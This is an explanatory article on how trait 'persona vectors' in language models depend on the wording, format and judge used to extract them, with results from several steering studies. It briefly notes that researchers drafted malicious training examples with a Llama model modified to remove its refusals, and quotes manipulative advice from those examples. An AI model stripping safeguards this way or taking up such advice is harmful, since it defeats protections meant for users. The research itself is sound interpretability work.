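# How far extracted trait directions depend on the prompts used to find them

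## How a trait direction is extracted from contrasting prompts

A trait direction is a vector inside a language model that researchers take to represent a character trait, such as evil, sycophancy or empathy. To find one, they run the model on text that shows the trait and on text that lacks it, then subtract the model's average internal state on the second set from its average on the first. They can add the vector to the model's internal state as it writes to strengthen the trait, or subtract it to weaken the trait. They can also use the vector to measure how strongly the trait is present as the model reads or answers. Much of the interest comes from AI safety, because developers could use such measurements to detect and correct traits like malice or flattery. However, the vector depends on the wording of the two sets of text as well as on the model.

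### Activations, directions and steering

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation, which may have several thousand entries. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer uses the list to compute a change and adds that change to the list. The running total is called the residual stream, which *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) defines as the vector at each layer's output.

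Because activations are lists of equal length, researchers can average and subtract them. The standard recipe is the difference of means. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of 53 traits in models with downloadable weights, gives it as

$$v = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x)$$

Here $D^+$ is the set of responses that express the trait, $D^-$ is the set of responses that do not, and $h(x)$ is the residual-stream activation at one chosen layer, averaged over the tokens of response $x$.

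Subtracting the average activation for kind answers from the average for cruel answers keeps every difference between the two averages, including differences unrelated to cruelty. Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and cruel answers average (5, 2) while kind answers average (1, 2). The difference is (4, 0), because the second number is the same on both sides and cancels out. Now suppose the cruel answers are also shorter, and the second number tracks length, so that they average (5, −1). The difference becomes (4, −3), and the "cruelty" direction points partly towards brevity.

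To compare two directions, researchers use cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. The two toy directions have a cosine of 16/(4 × 5) = 0.8. Two random vectors with thousands of dimensions almost always have a cosine near 0, so a cosine of 0.5 is far above chance even though the vectors are 60 degrees apart.

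Steering means adding a multiple of the direction to the residual stream during generation. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, write the step as $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$, where a positive coefficient $\alpha$ amplifies the trait and a negative one suppresses it. The same $\alpha$ is a bigger push when $v$ is longer or when the model's activations are smaller. Moskvoretskii and colleagues therefore use

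$$h \leftarrow h + c \cdot \mu \cdot \frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

where $\mu$ is the typical length of an activation at that layer, so that $c$ is the size of the push as a fraction of what is already there.

The same vector $v$ can also be used to read a trait from activations. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, score an activation $a$ by its projection, $s = a \cdot v / \|v\|$, which is the length of the part of $a$ that lies along $v$. Adding a cut-off on $s$ turns the direction into a probe, a simple classifier that detects a property from activations.

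### Contrastive activation addition

The older of the two procedures in common use is contrastive activation addition (CAA). Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built it on multiple-choice questions and tried it on Meta's Llama 2 Chat models. One question comes from a set on corrigibility, a willingness to let people correct or change the system. It tells the model that its developers want it to use more slang and less formal language, and asks whether it consents. Option A is yes and option B is no. From there:

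1. The researchers write the question out twice, once with the letter A appended as the answer and once with B. The two texts form a contrastive pair, meaning that they should differ only in whether they express the trait. Here A is the positive side.
2. They pass both texts through the model, which generates nothing, and record the residual-stream activation at one layer, at the token of the answer letter.
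3. They subtract the activation for B from the activation for A.
4. They do this for every question in the set (290 pairs for corrigibility, 1,000 for sycophancy) and average the differences.
5. To steer, they add the averaged vector, times a multiplier, at every token position after the user's prompt.

The activation at a single answer letter can reflect a trait because it draws on the whole question before it. When Panickssery and colleagues had the model continue from a supplied answer, it typically justified that answer. The format also keeps the two texts very close, since only the answer letter differs. But activations always separate by letter, whatever the behaviour, and this difference cancels out of the average only if the trait's answer is A about as often as it is B. The researchers also found a separation by behaviour, which appeared about a third of the way through the layers.

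In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the corrigibility vector raised the average probability of the corrigible answer on held-out questions from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered the sycophancy score from 0.63 to 0.56, but adding it also lowered the score slightly, to 0.60.

In CAA, the activation can be taken at a token other than the answer letter. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tried seven prompt types on 36 multiple-choice datasets. Some of these prompts end before the answer, so the question alone would be identical on both sides of the pair. To make the sides differ, they put an instruction or five worked examples before the question, encouraging the behaviour on one side and discouraging it on the other. They then read the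 activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. Cosine similarities between the vectors from the seven types ranged from 0.07 to 0.86.

### The automated persona-vector pipeline

CAA needs a suitable question set for each trait. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues published a pipeline that needs only a written description of the trait, from which a language model generates the other materials. A trait direction made this way is called a persona vector. Many later papers reimplement this pipeline.

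Karny and colleagues used the pipeline for an interface that shows people what personality their custom chatbot is likely to have before they talk to it. For empathy, they first had Claude Haiku 3.5 write five pairs of opposed system prompts, the standing instructions a chat model receives before the user's first message. In one pair, the positive prompt instructs the model to respond "with deep understanding" and with "compassion and genuine care", while the negative prompt instructs it to respond with "detachment, focusing only on facts and dismissing their emotional state as irrelevant". Haiku also wrote 40 questions to bring out the trait, such as how the model would support a close friend who has just lost a job.

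The target model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, then answered all 40 questions under each of the ten prompts, and the researchers stored the activations for each of the 400 answers. A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated how strongly each answer showed the trait, from 0 to 100. The researchers kept answers to positive prompts that scored above 50 and answers to negative prompts that scored below 50. They averaged the activations over all the tokens in each remaining answer, then averaged the results separately for the positive and negative prompts. They subtracted the negative mean from the positive one.

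The method relies on the model following system prompts. Moskvoretskii and colleagues wanted directions from base models, which continue text and have not yet been trained to follow such prompts. They replaced the system prompt with a third-person sketch of a character called Alex, and the question with the opening of a hypothetical, such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside". Each trait has five pairs of sketches and 20 such openings. The short excerpts below come from one pair for each trait.

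| Trait | From the sketch that calls for it | From the sketch that suppresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Evil | "a chillingly clear intent: to cause harm" | "guided by a strong ethical compass" |
| Sycophantic | "an almost pathological compulsion to please those around him" | "prides himself on intellectual honesty" |
| Impolite | "zero patience for social niceties" | "takes extraordinary care with the feelings of the people he speaks to" |
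| Humorous | "finds levity in everything" | "constitutionally serious" |

Each of these pairs differs in more than one respect. The impolite Alex is blunt because he regards pleasantries as dishonest, while his counterpart is patient and attentive. A difference of means over their answers will contain rudeness, and very probably some directness and impatience.

### Where the experimenter's words enter

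Every later step in the pipeline depends on how the trait is defined. Feng and colleagues extracted vectors for ten personality poles, each with a short description. Their description of "careless" includes being spontaneous, flexible and comfortable with improvisation, which many people would not call careless. Their description of "self-interested" includes skepticism and straightforward communication. A label can even suggest the wrong sign, so that someone who chose a vector by its name would steer the model the opposite way from what they intended. Panickssery and colleagues have a vector named Survival Instinct, yet the positive system prompt they wrote for that behaviour begins "You do not care about survival", their scoring rubric gives the highest score for comfort with being switched off, and in their sample reply the model with the vector added accepts being unplugged.

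The positive prompt then has the model act out the definition. Using five phrasings averages out the quirks of any single one, but the five usually come from one writer and form a single prompt family, a set of prompts that share a format and style of wording. Averaging doesn't remove what the whole family shares. The evil Alex, for example, takes satisfaction in the pain he causes, so his sketch leads the model to show sadism, which is only one facet (one of several distinct forms) of evil. Grammar also matters. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) takes one vector from an "I am X" framing, where the model is meant to show the trait, and another from "You are X", where the model responds to a user who shows it.

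Feng and colleagues tested how changing the model that writes the prompts affects steering. On PersonalityBench, an external benchmark of personality control, vectors averaged 9.60 when Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking wrote the prompts and 8.93 when a Qwen model with about one billion parameters did. The experiment does not show whether the two sets of vectors point the same way.

The choice of negative matters as much as the positive prompt, though it gets less attention. Write $m^+$ and $m^-$ for the mean activations under the two opposed prompts, and $m^0$ for the mean when the model has no instruction about the trait. Then

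$$m^+ - m^- = (m^+ - m^0) + (m^0 - m^-)$$

A direction extracted from opposite prompts is therefore the sum of two shifts, from the default to the trait and from the opposite to the default. If a chat model told to be ethical behaves much as it always does, the second shift is small, and it hardly matters whether the negative prompt is opposite or neutral. If the negative prompt asks for cold detachment, the second shift may be large, and the "empathy" direction is partly a direction away from coldness. A neutral negative prompt removes that part. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) recorded such a baseline using four bland system prompts, such as "Respond as yourself", and one run with no system prompt. It contrasted this baseline with the average of hundreds of role-played characters to get a direction for the model's ordinary Assistant persona.

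Because both sides answer the same questions, the subject matter largely cancels out. The trait still appears only in the situations the questions cover, so an empathy vector drawn from job losses and other personal troubles may be a poor guide to empathy in replies to a tax query. Lu and colleagues used the same 240 questions for every role, so that differences between role vectors could not come from differences in the questions. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), which reuses their trait list, mixes questions on opinion, ethics, technical explanation, autobiographical reflection and everyday advice so that no single domain dominates.

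The judge's rubric determines which answers are kept. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, an answer should score 50 or more if the trait is "at least somewhat present", so a faint trace is enough to keep a positive answer. *Persona Matters* (2026) also requires a score of at least 50 for coherence. Filtering can remove many of a trait's examples. Karny and colleagues suspect that refusals reduced the number of answers for their safety-relevant traits and made those vectors less faithful. The choice of judge model seems to matter less than the rubric. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1-mini with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and kept the prompts and thresholds fixed, each trait's new vector had a cosine of at least 0.93 with the old one. Feng and colleagues had three human experts rate 200 responses and found an average correlation of 0.91 with the GPT judge. Because the experts used the same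 rubric as the judge, their agreement supports the scoring but doesn't test the rubric's definition of the trait.

The choice of token position also determines how much the wording of the prompts affects the vector. *Persona Matters* computes three versions of each vector: an average over the prompt's tokens, an average over the response's tokens, and the final prompt token alone. It uses the response average in its experiments. A vector from prompt tokens reflects the model's state as it processes the experimenter's instruction. A vector from response tokens is closer to behaviour, but the system prompt is normally still in context as the model answers, so the average could retain some trace of having received the instruction.

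Choosing the layer doesn't involve prompt wording either, but it does make the vector depend on the test used to compare layers. Feng and colleagues compared how well steering worked at five layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and chose layer 20. With the same coefficient, the score for "careless" was 15.6 at layer 15 and 84.4 at layer 20.

### Three claims about a direction

Researchers may claim that adding an extracted direction changes behaviour, that its presence in an activation indicates the trait, or that it represents the model's default disposition, meaning how the model behaves when no prompt asks it to show or suppress the trait. Papers often move from one of these claims to another, but each needs its own evidence.

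To show that a direction changes behaviour, researchers have to steer the model along it on questions that were not used in the extraction, then compare the answers with unsteered ones. At a coefficient of 1, Feng and colleagues' "careless" vector raised the judged score from 2.8 to 83.8. Such results need a control because any large change to the activations may disturb a model, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues also tested random and shuffled vectors. A positive result shows that the model responds to steering, but not how often its activations lie along that direction without steering.

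Testing whether a direction detects a trait requires labelled text from outside the extraction set, and a count of false alarms as well as hits. Panickssery and colleagues coloured the tokens of sample replies by their cosine with a vector, and phrases such as "I cannot help" scored high for refusal. This is suggestive, but it rests on a few displayed replies. Karny and colleagues had Haiku write 25 new system prompts per trait, which asked for the trait at levels from 1 to 5. The requested level explained between 73% and 90% of the variation in projection scores for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, and 34% for hallucination.

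Those figures should be discounted somewhat because Haiku wrote both the test prompts and the extraction prompts, and the researchers used the same regression to pick the layer. Each label is the level of empathy that the prompt requested, so the score detects a request for empathy. Whether the chatbot then behaves empathetically has to be measured separately. Karny and colleagues also noticed that shorter prompts got scores of higher magnitude than longer ones with equivalent content, which would not happen if the score detected only the trait.

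The claim about default disposition is the hardest to support, because the usual extraction does not measure it. Both averages come from a model under instruction, and $m^0$ does not appear in $m^+ - m^-$. Two models could have identical trait directions even if one is kind by default and the other cruel. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) raises a related objection to CAA as a steering method. CAA does not account for how much of the behaviour the model already shows in a given context, so the same multiplier can produce different results.

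A model's default behavior has to be measured without trait instructions. Feng and colleagues' unsteered scores (93.5 for dependable, 90.8 for compassionate, 7.7 for self-interested) are such measurements, and they were obtained without using any vector. To tie a direction to the default, researchers would have to show that projections taken without trait instructions predict how strongly the model shows the trait under the same conditions. Lu and colleagues provide part of such a test. They compared the default Assistant's mean activation with 240 trait vectors and found that Llama 3.3 70B's was closest to traits such as strategic, patient and diplomatic, and Gemma 2 27B's to calm and methodical. The default activation was recorded without instructions, but the trait vectors came from prompted performances, so the match shows only which performances the default resembles. Lu and colleagues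 also found that a conversation's position on their Assistant direction after one turn correlated moderately with the rate of harmful answers on the next (r between 0.39 and 0.52). The first turns contained role prompts, so the correlation describes a model playing roles, and a test of its default disposition would have to omit those prompts.

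## Comparing directions extracted with reworded prompts

The most direct way to find out how much a trait direction depends on its prompts is to extract it again with different ones. The experimenter keeps the model, trait, layer and token positions fixed, writes a second prompt family, and takes the cosine similarity of the two vectors. A cosine near 1 means changing the prompts made little difference, while a low cosine means a substantial part of at least one vector came from its particular prompts.

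A small change might be a paraphrase within a family, such as replacing "respond with compassion" with "answer compassionately". A larger one is a change of format, for example from multiple-choice questions to free answers, or from a character sketch to a dialogue. The experimenter can also keep the format and have a different language model write the prompts, or keep every prompt and change only the judge model, which affects the vector by changing which answers are kept. A high cosine after one of these changes doesn't guarantee a high cosine after the others. Researchers have tested changes of format and judge. Feng and colleagues tested a change of prompt writer but compared only how well the vectors steer, and hardly anyone has studied close paraphrase.

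Two extractions differ slightly even when the prompts are identical, because each averages over a limited number of examples. The cosine between directions from different prompt families should therefore be compared with the cosine between extractions from the same family. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), the thesis version of the study by Braun and colleagues, compared vectors from random subsets of contrastive pairs with a vector computed from 500 pairs. For most of the 36 datasets, the cosine passed 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. These figures are slightly high because the subsets came from the same 500 pairs. With only 5 to 30 pairs, vectors from a single prompt type varied enough to hide any real difference between types.

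A fair comparison also requires vectors from the same layer. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares vectors meant to make a model's written reasoning reflect more accurately what determined its answer. In Google's Gemma-3 12B, vectors from three kinds of prompt cue had pairwise cosines of 0.49 to 0.82, and the vector from a fourth kind did not align with them. Across question sets, three vectors had pairwise cosines of 0.72 to 0.91, while a fourth, taken from layer 3, aligned with none of them. That mismatch may be due more to the very early layer than to the questions. A separate set of vectors, reconstructed at one common middle layer, had a mean cosine of 0.88 across cues.

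### Seven prompt types for the same questions

Braun and colleagues' study of CAA vectors is the cleanest comparison of formats because it keeps the underlying questions the same. Its seven prompt types use one or more of three components: the encouraging or discouraging instruction, the five worked examples and a filled-in answer. For each prompt type and each of the 36 datasets, they extracted a vector from layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-chat using 250 questions, then tested it on 500 others. All the test questions had the same plain format, whichever prompt type had produced the vector.

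| Vectors compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Same prompt type, different large samples (200 to 500 questions) | above 0.99 |
| The three types with a filled-in answer plus an instruction, examples or both | 0.61 to 0.86 |
| All four types with a filled-in answer | 0.25 to 0.86 |
| The three types that end before the answer | 0.32 to 0.44 |
| All seven types | 0.07 to 0.86 |

The differences in the lower rows come from the prompts and from where the researchers read the activation. The first row shows that sampling noise cannot explain them.

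The reading position matters because a transformer uses the activation at each token to predict the next token. When the prompt ends without an answer, the model uses the activation at the last token to predict A or B. When the answer is filled in, the researchers read the activation at the answer letter, which the model uses to predict what comes next. In Braun and colleagues' sample prompt, that would be a closing bracket. Because the two activations are used for different predictions, the difference between positive and negative prompts at one position may not point in the same direction as the difference at the other, even if both reflect the same behaviour.

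Reading position explains only part of the difference. The three prompt types that end before the answer are read at the same position. One has the instruction, another has the worked examples, and the third has both. The cosine between any two of their vectors is still at most 0.44. Adding an instruction or examples to the original filled-in format can also lower the cosine with the original vector to 0.25.

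These different vectors steer about equally well. Braun and colleagues measured steering by the gap between the model's logits for the two answers. A logit is the raw score a model gives a candidate token before converting scores to probabilities. Averaged over the datasets, all seven types moved the gap in the intended direction, and none was clearly best. But all seven were unreliable, moving the gap the wrong way on 29% to 43% of test questions, depending on the type. Across individual datasets, that share ranged from 3% to 50%.

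The thesis also compares the prompt types by dataset and by individual question. If vectors from one prompt type steered a dataset well, vectors from the others usually did too, with correlations across datasets often above 0.8. Correlations across individual questions were much more mixed, and many were negative for the prompt type with only worked examples. So two vectors with the same average effect may be affecting the answers to different questions.

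Braun interprets the vectors as different straight-line approximations to one behaviour that the model represents in a more complicated way. On this view, how well a behaviour can be steered depends on the model's representation of it, and rewording the prompts only changes the approximation, which would explain why datasets keep roughly the same ranking. But the results would look much the same if each vector combined a part related to the behaviour with a part specific to its prompts, and both parts could shift the balance between A and B. Average steering scores cannot distinguish these accounts because different directions can have the same effect, a problem that *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses. Braun also notes that the common test format may have favoured vectors extracted with a filled-in answer.

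### When consistent examples predict steering

A steering vector's training examples can help predict whether it will work. Braun and colleagues measured directional agreement, the cosine between each training pair's activation difference and the steering vector, which is the average of those differences. Agreement was high in the six datasets that steered best, while in the six that steered worst the differences pointed in scattered directions, some perpendicular to the average. Higher agreement was associated with larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering shifted answers in the wrong direction.

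The lengths of the vectors contain the same information, because differences that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged. Braun divided each difference's length by the length of the steering vector. The ratio was centred near 2 for the most steerable datasets and exceeded 4 on average for the least steerable. If all the differences in a dataset had the same length, their mean cosine with the steering vector would be one divided by this ratio, or about 0.5 for the most steerable datasets and below 0.25 for the least steerable.

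This evidence is correlational, as Braun points out, and comes from comparing datasets within the original filled-in format. Directional agreement is a poor guide for choosing between formats, because prompts with an instruction produced much more consistent differences but steered no better than the rest. When these prompts ended before the answer, as few as 10 pairs gave a vector with a cosine above 0.95 to the vector from the full set for most datasets.

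A likely reason is that the same encouraging and discouraging instructions precede every question in a dataset, so any difference between the two instructions recurs in every pair, even if it is unrelated to the behaviour. The persona-vector pipeline also repeats each system prompt over many questions, so consistent differences there may partly reflect the repeated text.

### From multiple choice to free text

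All seven of these prompt types are multiple-choice, whereas the persona-vector pipeline uses open-ended answers. No study described here extracts the same trait both ways, but Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) made a similar comparison in *Causality ≠ Invariance* for simple relations between words, such as antonyms, synonyms and past tenses. They gave Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models a few examples of a relation and asked them to complete it for a new word. The examples came in three formats: open-ended English, open-ended French or Spanish, and multiple choice.

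They computed function vectors from these prompts. A function vector is the sum of the outputs of the few attention heads that most affect whether the model gets the relation right. Attention heads are the components of a layer that move information between tokens. In Llama 3.1 70B, the function vectors grouped by prompt format instead of by relation. The mean cosine similarity between vectors from the same format was 0.90, while open-ended and multiple-choice prompts for the same relation gave nearly perpendicular vectors.

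The researchers identified the extra content by steering the model with each vector on a prompt that mixed antonyms with translations into French and ended with the word "salty". The antonym vector from English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The one from French prompts made the first pieces of French words more likely. The one from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, evidently because it had picked up the layout of the options.

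Trait directions should suffer less from this. A function vector is an average over prompts that show the relation, with nothing subtracted, whereas a difference of means largely cancels any layout that the positive and negative prompts share. The difference would still include any effect of the format on how the model expresses the trait, which Opiełka and colleagues' figures do not measure.

They also looked for attention heads whose outputs were similar for the same relation in any format, and summed those outputs instead. The resulting vectors raised "sweet" by 49, 54 and 35 points when extracted from the English, French and multiple-choice prompts. These vectors were more consistent across formats than function vectors, but generally had smaller effects when the extraction and test formats matched. The two methods selected almost entirely different heads, with no overlap among the top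 five in Llama 3.1 70B, so at least for these relations, the heads that steered most strongly were not the ones that stayed the same across formats.

### Evil in three formats

Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran the closest test for persona vectors. They extracted a vector for evil from the base model OLMo-3-7B using three prompt formats. They tested only one trait because the extra prompts took a lot of human work, and they chose evil because it was the easiest to steer.

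- **Description** is their standard format, the sketch of Alex followed by the opening of a hypothetical.
- **Dialogue** shows the model short everyday conversations in which Alex gives malicious or decent advice, then a new conversation that stops just before Alex's turn. GPT-5.1 drafted the conversations and the researchers edited them.
- **Narration** shows the model example stories, then a neutral scenario to continue as a story. Leading models routinely refused to write the malicious examples, so the researchers drafted them with a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct modified to remove its refusals, then selected and rewrote the results by hand.

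The vectors from the three formats had pairwise cosines below 0.5. Changing the format changed the vectors far more than changing the judge did. Within a format, the vectors from the two judges, GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had cosines of 0.99 for description, 0.93 for dialogue and 0.98 for narration. When both the format and the judge differed, the cosines were 0.47 for description and dialogue, 0.48 for description and narration, and 0.43 for dialogue and narration.

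Some of the gap between formats could still be noise. Only 14% of the dialogue pairs passed the filter for trait expression and coherence, compared with 28% for narration and 72% for description. If the dialogue format began with 100 pairs, as the standard extraction did, its vector was computed from about 14. The judge comparison can't fully rule out noise, because two judges that keep mostly the same answers will give similar vectors even when the sample is small. But the instruction-based vectors in Braun's thesis were already stable with 10 pairs, so a small sample does not always produce a noisy vector. Extracting another vector from a second, independent set of dialogue answers would show whether noise explains part of the gap.

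The researchers then steered the model with each vector on test prompts in all three formats. They also tried a combined vector, computed from all the answers that passed the filter. The table shows how much steering raised the judged evil score, which is on a scale from 0 to 100. Unsteered scores were between 1 and 2.

| Source of the vector | Description tests | Dialogue tests | Narration tests | Mean coherence |
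|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | +11.2 | +21.5 | +6.7 | 56.0 |
| Dialogue | +8.8 | +18.8 | +3.7 | 70.7 |
| Narration | +7.7 | +25.5 | +5.8 | 71.6 |
| Combined | +9.0 | +20.1 | +8.3 | 64.4 |

Every vector raised the score in every format, although the effect of the dialogue vector on narration was not statistically significant (p = 0.064). The test format made more difference than the source of the vector. All four vectors easily pushed dialogues towards evil, but stories were hard to push. The description vector raised the score somewhat more than the dialogue vector in every column, but it also made the text less coherent. The standard deviations run from 18 to 35 points, well above most of the average effects, so small differences between rows mean little.

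The rankings are also unstable. On dialogue tests judged by GPT-4.1-mini, the dialogue vector was the weakest of the four. When DeepSeek selected the answers for extraction and scored the results, the dialogue vector was the strongest, with a mean score of 47.8 against 33.3 for description and 33.9 for narration. The dialogue vectors from the two judges were nearly the same, so most of this reversal probably comes from the scoring or chance.

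Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated the comparison on Apertus-8B, another open base model, and again found cosines below 0.5. On this model, the strongest vector on each kind of test was the one extracted in the same format. The dialogue vector scored 18.6 on dialogue tests but only 5.3 on narration, where the narration vector scored 21.3. A developer who tested the dialogue vector only on dialogues would therefore have overestimated how well it works.

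### Which kind of evil

The vectors also brought out different kinds of evil. GPT-4.1 sorted the steered answers that scored above 50 into four categories from the psychologist Roy Baumeister: instrumental evil (harm as a means to another end), threatened egotism (attacking someone who has challenged the attacker), idealism (harm justified by a moral cause), and sadism (harm for pleasure). In OLMo, instrumental evil was the most common category for every vector. The description vector produced more threatened egotism, while the dialogue vector produced more idealism and very little sadism.

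The lack of sadism fits the wording of the dialogue examples. In one, a friend has learned a colleague's secret, and Alex suggests mentioning it "when you want them to feel scared or guilty". In another, Alex recommends being cold to a worried colleague so that the colleague tries harder to please. Both examples show manipulation with a purpose, whereas the description prompts include a sketch of a man who enjoys causing pain.

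In Apertus, however, the dialogue vector brought out more sadism, along with a good deal of threatened egotism. The facet differed between the two models, so it doesn't depend only on the wording of the examples. Probably the prompts make some forms of evil easier to express, and each model has its own tendencies among them.

The facet labels are less reliable than the cosines. Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's labels with human labels, and they matched on all six cases of sadism. But GPT-4.1 missed three of seven cases of idealism, and the sample contained only two cases of threatened egotism. The finding that formats differ in their mix of facets is plausible, but confirming the finer differences would require a larger check.

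### Estimating the shared part

Vectors with a cosine of 0.47 clearly share something, but none of these papers estimates how much. The calculation below uses simple assumptions to illustrate this, and its results are not measurements.

Suppose that each prompt family $i$ gives a vector of length 1, made up of a part $s$ that every family shares and a part $u_i$ of its own. Suppose also that each $u_i$ is perpendicular to $s$ and to the own parts of all the other families. Then for two families $i$ and $j$,

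$$v_i = s + u_i, \qquad \cos(v_i, v_j) = (s+u_i)\cdot(s+u_j) = \|s\|^2 = \rho$$

The other products are zero, so the cosine between two families equals $\rho$, the shared part's fraction of the squared length. The cosine between any one vector and the shared part is $\sqrt{\rho}$, which is larger.

Averaging over $k$ families leaves $s$ unchanged, while the own parts partly cancel and their squared length falls from $1-\rho$ to $(1-\rho)/k$. The average $\bar v$ therefore lies closer to the shared part:

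$$\cos(\bar v, s) = \sqrt{\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}}$$

| Cosine between families | One family | Average of three | Average of five | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The middle row uses the cosine between the evil vectors from the description and dialogue formats. Under these assumptions, 47% of the squared length of either vector is shared and 53% is specific to the format. A single vector has a cosine of 0.69 with the shared part, and the average of vectors from five formats has a cosine of 0.90 with it.

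Collecting more answers within one format would not have this effect, because the average would converge on $s + u_i$, whose cosine with $s$ is still 0.69. This could explain how vectors from one of Braun and colleagues' prompt types matched each other at 0.99 while having little in common with vectors from another type. It is better to spread 1,000 answers over several formats than to collect them all in one, provided each format gets enough for a stable vector.

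The result also depends on how the researcher combines the formats. Moskvoretskii and colleagues' combined vector pools individual answers, so a format with a higher pass rate counts for more. If all three formats began with equal numbers of pairs, the description format would supply about 63% of the pairs that passed. Under the same assumptions, the pooled vector would have a cosine of about 0.95 with the description vector and 0.81 with the shared part. Computing a vector for each format, scaling each to length 1 and averaging them would raise the cosine with the shared part to 0.85.

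The calculation assumes that every pair of families has the same cosine. This is nearly true of the three cosines for evil, which lie between 0.43 and 0.48, but not of Braun and colleagues' figures, which range from 0.07 to 0.86. Their seven prompt types form clusters, and a plain average would be weighted towards the four with a filled-in answer. When cosines are this uneven, it makes sense to average within clusters first. The calculation also counts sampling noise as part of $u_i$, and more answers from the same family do reduce that component.

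The most important limitation is that the shared part may be an artefact. Averaging removes what differs between prompt families and keeps what they share, including their flaws. If cruel answers are shorter than kind ones in every family, the average will include a direction for brevity, as in the toy example of the difference of means. The three formats for evil are all in English, describe a person's conduct, and contrast malice with decency. Their shared part could include hostile vocabulary or the presence of a victim, as well as any representation of evil itself. More formats would help only if some of them broke these patterns, for instance by including malicious answers written in a warm, polite tone.

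The shared part of a vector is also not necessarily what makes it steer well. In Opiełka and colleagues' experiments, the strongest steering came from heads whose outputs varied with format. An averaged trait direction might represent the trait better but steer less effectively. On OLMo, the combined evil vector did best on narration but was in the middle of the range on the other two formats.

### Close paraphrase

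No one appears to have reworded the system prompts in the persona-vector pipeline, keeping their format and meaning, and published the cosines between the resulting vectors. The materials for such a test already exist. Moskvoretskii and colleagues wrote five pairs of sketches for each trait, and Lu and colleagues generated five pairs of system prompts and thousands of answers for each of 240 traits. Both groups averaged over the pairs without comparing them.

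The nearest evidence comes from programming. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) describes experiments that take a model's internal representation of part of a program from one prompt, the donor, and insert it while the model processes another, the recipient. In the original experiments, both prompts used the same wording for the description. In one variation, the researchers averaged the donor representation over four phrasings and used one of the four in the recipient. In another, the donor used one of three phrasings, chosen at random, and the recipient used a phrasing outside that set. The insertions still mostly worked, but less often than with fixed wording, and averaging over phrasings appeared to make the drop smaller.

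This suggests that paraphrase has a moderate effect, at least on representations of code. Trait prompts may be more sensitive, because near-synonyms for a trait often differ in meaning. For example, a set of prompts for evil could include both "cruel", which suggests sadism, and "ruthless", which suggests harm as a means to an end.

Anyone who runs the pipeline can measure the effect with answers they already have:

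1. Compute a separate vector for each pair of system prompts, using the same layer and token positions throughout.
2. Divide the questions into two halves at random, and compute each pair's vector on each half.
3. Take the cosine between the two halves for the same prompt pair. This is the baseline for sampling noise and for differences between questions.
4. Take the cosine between different prompt pairs, always using one half of the questions for the first and the other half for the second. If both vectors came from the same questions, the overlap would make them look more alike.

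Dividing the cosine between different prompt pairs (step 4) by the cosine between two halves for the same pair (step 3) roughly corrects for noise, if the noise is about equal for all the pairs. If the cosine is 0.72 between different pairs and 0.80 between halves, the corrected figure is 0.90, so paraphrasing has changed the direction only modestly. If the cosine between different pairs were 0.40 instead, the corrected figure would be 0.50, and a vector from any single phrasing would poorly represent the vectors from the others. The pipeline usually averages over five phrasings, which would hide this variation unless the researcher computed the separate vectors.

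## Finding out what else a direction encodes

A direction that stays the same across many prompt families may still contain more than the trait, because all the families may share an unwanted difference between their positive and negative prompts. *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) lists length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and the framing of the task as differences that often slip in. Persona-vector prompts can add others. The positive prompt usually contains words for the trait, so the direction may partly reflect vocabulary. It also tells a polite assistant to be cruel or to flatter, so the direction may partly reflect obedience to an unusual instruction. And it often casts the model as someone else, while the negative prompt describes something close to the usual Assistant, so the direction may also reflect role-play.

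### How confounds get in

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) describes an experiment with a deliberate confound. The researchers took ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering, and sorted the instructions into five topic groups. They made one dataset with the natural mix of topics and another of equal size with about 90% of its examples from one group. One of their methods subtracts the average over all examples from the average for the concept. With the skewed data, the resulting vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, and its steering score dropped from 0.565 to 0.306. When they used the topic labels to remove the vector's component along the topic direction, the score rose to 0.583. The skewed data evidently still contained enough information about the concept, and the topic content in the vector had lowered the score. This repair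 requires knowing the confound in advance.

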